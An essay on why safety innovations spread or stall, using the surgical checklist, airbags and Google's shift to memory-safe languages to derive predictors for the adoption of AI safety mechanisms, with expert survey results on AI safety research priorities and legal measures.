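- simplicity
- ease of trial on a small scale
- results that other people can see

Rogers wrote that the five attributes explain 49 to 87 percent of the variation in how fast innovations spread. Later reviewers were less confident. In 1982, Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein reviewed 75 studies and found that only relative advantage, compatibility and simplicity were consistently linked to adoption. They also criticized the studies for usually asking people about an innovation after they had adopted it, because answers given then can't show that the attributes predict adoption. In 2004, Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues concluded from research on health services that the attributes depend on the adopter, since a practice that is simple for one hospital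 may disrupt another. But they also found that innovations rarely spread if adopters see no advantage in them.

Safety measures are preventive innovations. Rogers noted that such innovations spread slowly because their benefit is the absence of a harmful event and comes late, if at all.

To study why governments act on some proposals and ignore others, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He described three largely separate processes: problems gain and lose attention, specialists work on proposals, and elections and public opinion change what is politically possible. A "policy window" opens when a disaster or a new administration brings the three together. Windows close quickly, so the proposal that passes is usually one that specialists had already prepared. The theory's weakness is that windows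 are much easier to recognize afterwards than to predict.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The surgical team goes through them aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Toronto and Ifakara, Tanzania. According to NEJM Clinician, major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent of patients, and deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 percent.

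The checklist was almost ideal by Rogers's criteria. It was cheap and simple, a team could try it in a morning, and it appeared to halve deaths. Hospitals around the world adopted it, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted checklists with the three months after, covering over 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed. These results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 20 percent in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009.

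One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals formally adopted the checklist but their surgical teams weren't really using it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard, who doubted the almost perfect compliance those hospitals reported. A nurse can tick 19 boxes without the team discussing the items.

Another possibility is that the 2009 study exaggerated the benefit. It compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, so anything else that improved in the meantime would be counted as an effect of the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

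Scotland's experience favors Leape's explanation. Hospitals there introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarizes a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues, which linked the checklist to a 36.6 percent relative reduction in deaths and found no similar trend among patients who did not have surgery. But the program included other measures, so the checklist's share of the reduction is unclear.

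Ontario's hospitals also could not see whether the checklist was working. A typical hospital did about 1,000 operations in three months and would have expected seven deaths. If the checklist had prevented a third of them, there would have been two or three fewer deaths, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. Hospitals could, however, see their compliance rate every month. Rogers's attributes may therefore predict that people will adopt a measure, but not that they will use it properly.

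### Airbags

American regulators first proposed requiring airbags in 1969. The requirement took full effect in cars 28 years later.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The federal auto safety agency proposes a rule on inflatable restraints |
| 1972 | It orders automatic protection (airbags or self-fastening belts) in all cars from August 1975, but a court blocks the order over flaws in the test dummies |
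| 1976 | The Ford administration drops the requirement in favor of a trial |
| 1977 | The Carter administration reinstates it, to begin with 1982 models |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration cancels it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules the cancellation unlawful |
| 1984 | A new rule phases in automatic protection from 1987 models |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and light trucks a year later |

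Carmakers objected that airbags were expensive and unreliable, that seat belts protected people for less money, and that customers wouldn't pay for airbags. General Motors offered them on some models from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000 cars with them, which airbag supporters blamed on half-hearted marketing. The industry also warned, correctly, that airbags could injure children and people sitting too close. Frontal airbags killed more than 290 people between 1990 and 2008, mostly in cars made before regulators allowed gentler designs. The federal safety agency estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives from 1987 to 2017.

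The public could also reject a safety device. Most 1974 car models had an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in October 1974. The interlock worked as designed, but it was not compatible, in Rogers's sense, with what drivers wanted.

Insurers, who pay for injuries, kept the airbag proposal alive. Allstate promoted airbags in the 1970s, and several companies gave discounts on cars that had them. When the Reagan administration cancelled the rule, State Farm sued. The Supreme Court found that the government had not even considered an airbag-only requirement, and wrote that the auto industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Insurers have so far played a different role with AI, which several have asked to exclude from ordinary policies.

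Kingdon's theory explains the reversals better than it explains the final law. The rule changed with almost every new administration, as the theory would suggest, but no disaster preceded the 1991 act. Carmakers had already begun to market airbags by the time Congress required them. Chrysler started making driver's airbags standard in 1988 and advertised them under Lee Iacocca, who had lobbied President Nixon against the requirement while at Ford. In 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers survived, which finally gave the public visible evidence that airbags worked.

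### Memory-safe languages at Google

Programs written in C or C++ can read or write outside the memory set aside for them, and attackers exploit these mistakes to take over devices. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent nearly all of these mistakes. In effect, the Rust compiler verifies one narrow property of ordinary code without requiring programmers to write a specification.

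Google's Android team began to favor memory-safe languages for new code around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. The figures below come from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 |
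| 2024 | 36 (projected in September) | 24% |
| 2025 | Not given | Below 20% |

Most of Android's code was still unsafe in 2024. Flaws fell anyway because they are concentrated in new code, and people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If a flaw survives for *λ* years on average, the fraction left after *t* years is

exp(−*t*/*λ*)

With *λ* = 2.5, the value Google used in a simulation based on its own projects, five-year-old code has exp(−2), or about 14 percent, of its original flaws. Applying that fraction to the 223 flaws of 2019 gives about 30 for 2024, close to the projected 36. The match is partly luck, because Google kept writing some unsafe code and was also improving its other defenses.

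Google warned that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation, but pointed out that other projects with the same defenses had not seen a similar shift. The share of flaws can also fall just because other kinds become more common. Android's November 2026 updates alone patched over 200 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The drop in the absolute number from 2019 to 2024 is therefore the better evidence.

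Programmers also benefited directly from Rust. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that the team undoes medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These are a company's figures about its own strategy, and the two languages may attract different tasks, but they fit Rogers's theory well. Rust had a relative advantage apart from security, worked alongside existing code, and let the team start with one component. Rust is weakest on simplicity, since programmers have to learn it, and Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains much of the improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024.

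Google both controlled Android's code and bore much of the cost of its flaws, so it switched without a shock or law forcing it to.

### What experts expected for AI

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) invited 515 researchers to rate up to 105 areas of AI safety and security research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They scored each area they rated from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving it would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and on tractability (whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). An area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

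| Rank (of 76) | Research area | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception and scheming | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 19.70 | 9 |
| 32 | Debate | 14.35 | 10 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust architectures | 13.06 | 12 |
| 49 | Monitoring built into hardware | 12.50 | 6–7 |
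| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 11.80 | 11 |
| 69 | RLAIF | 8.68 | 10 |

The experts preferred evaluation and monitoring to theory, but the exact order of the areas is unreliable. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third. Respondents also chose which areas to rate, and may have favored their own. Twenty-nine areas had too few ratings to rank. The experts disagreed most about verifiable architectures.

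The ranking doesn't forecast adoption. RLAIF ranked low even though developers already used it widely. An area can score badly because another $10 million would add little to what companies already spend. A high score for tests of dangerous abilities also doesn't mean a developer will act on the results.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a RAND study, surveyed 24 US experts on 11 categories of legal measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in each round and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts ranked incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising measures. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors last.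 They doubted that most of the measures were feasible, increasingly so with each round, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years.

The panel has proved partly right. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the states have acted first. However, Illinois has since made audits mandatory. The panel's 24 members, all from one country, were assessing the politics of early 2025 and could not have anticipated the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. In Kingdon's theory, a shock of that sort can make an unlikely proposal viable.

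*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) examined whether companies could comply with disclosure, registration, licensing and audit requirements, and whether compliance would reduce the harm. It warned that licensing would need a capable agency and agreed tests, which could take years to set up. Companies could evade rules based on a compute threshold, for instance by combining the outputs of several models that each fall below it. Audits could become "rubber stamps". Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs were going into government, so few people were available to run any of these schemes.

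Guha and colleagues recommended incident reporting, which needs few resources, and private audits under government supervision. Legislators later adopted reporting, but in a much narrower form. A feasibility analysis can show that a government is able to run a scheme, but not how much of the scheme will remain after negotiations.

### Candidate predictors

The histories suggest five things to look for in an AI safety mechanism:

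1. **The adopter gains something besides safety.** Rust saved Google's programmers time, and RLHF made models more useful. The Clipper chip offered its buyers nothing that free software didn't.
2. **People can adopt it in small steps.** Android's team changed only new code. A carmaker can also start with a few models, as General Motors did, but that was not enough without demand.
3. **Somebody who pays for the harm has power over the decision.** Insurers took the airbag case to the Supreme Court, while Google controlled the code whose flaws it had to fix.
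4. **A worked-out proposal is ready when politics changes.** Regulators could revive the airbag rule in 1977 because they had already written it. Aviation's reporting system began within two years of a fatal crash, after one airline had tried something similar.
5. **Outsiders can measure the result as well as compliance.** Android's flaw counts showed whether the new languages were working, but Ontario's compliance rates did not show whether patients were safer. This predicts working use more than initial adoption.

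Three main histories are too few to separate the effects of five predictors, especially when most of the successes had several at once. All three measures also eventually spread, and the only clear failures here are the seat-belt interlock and the Clipper chip. A proper test would list proposals from one year, score them on the five predictors before anybody knew the outcome, and count how many were in working use a decade later.
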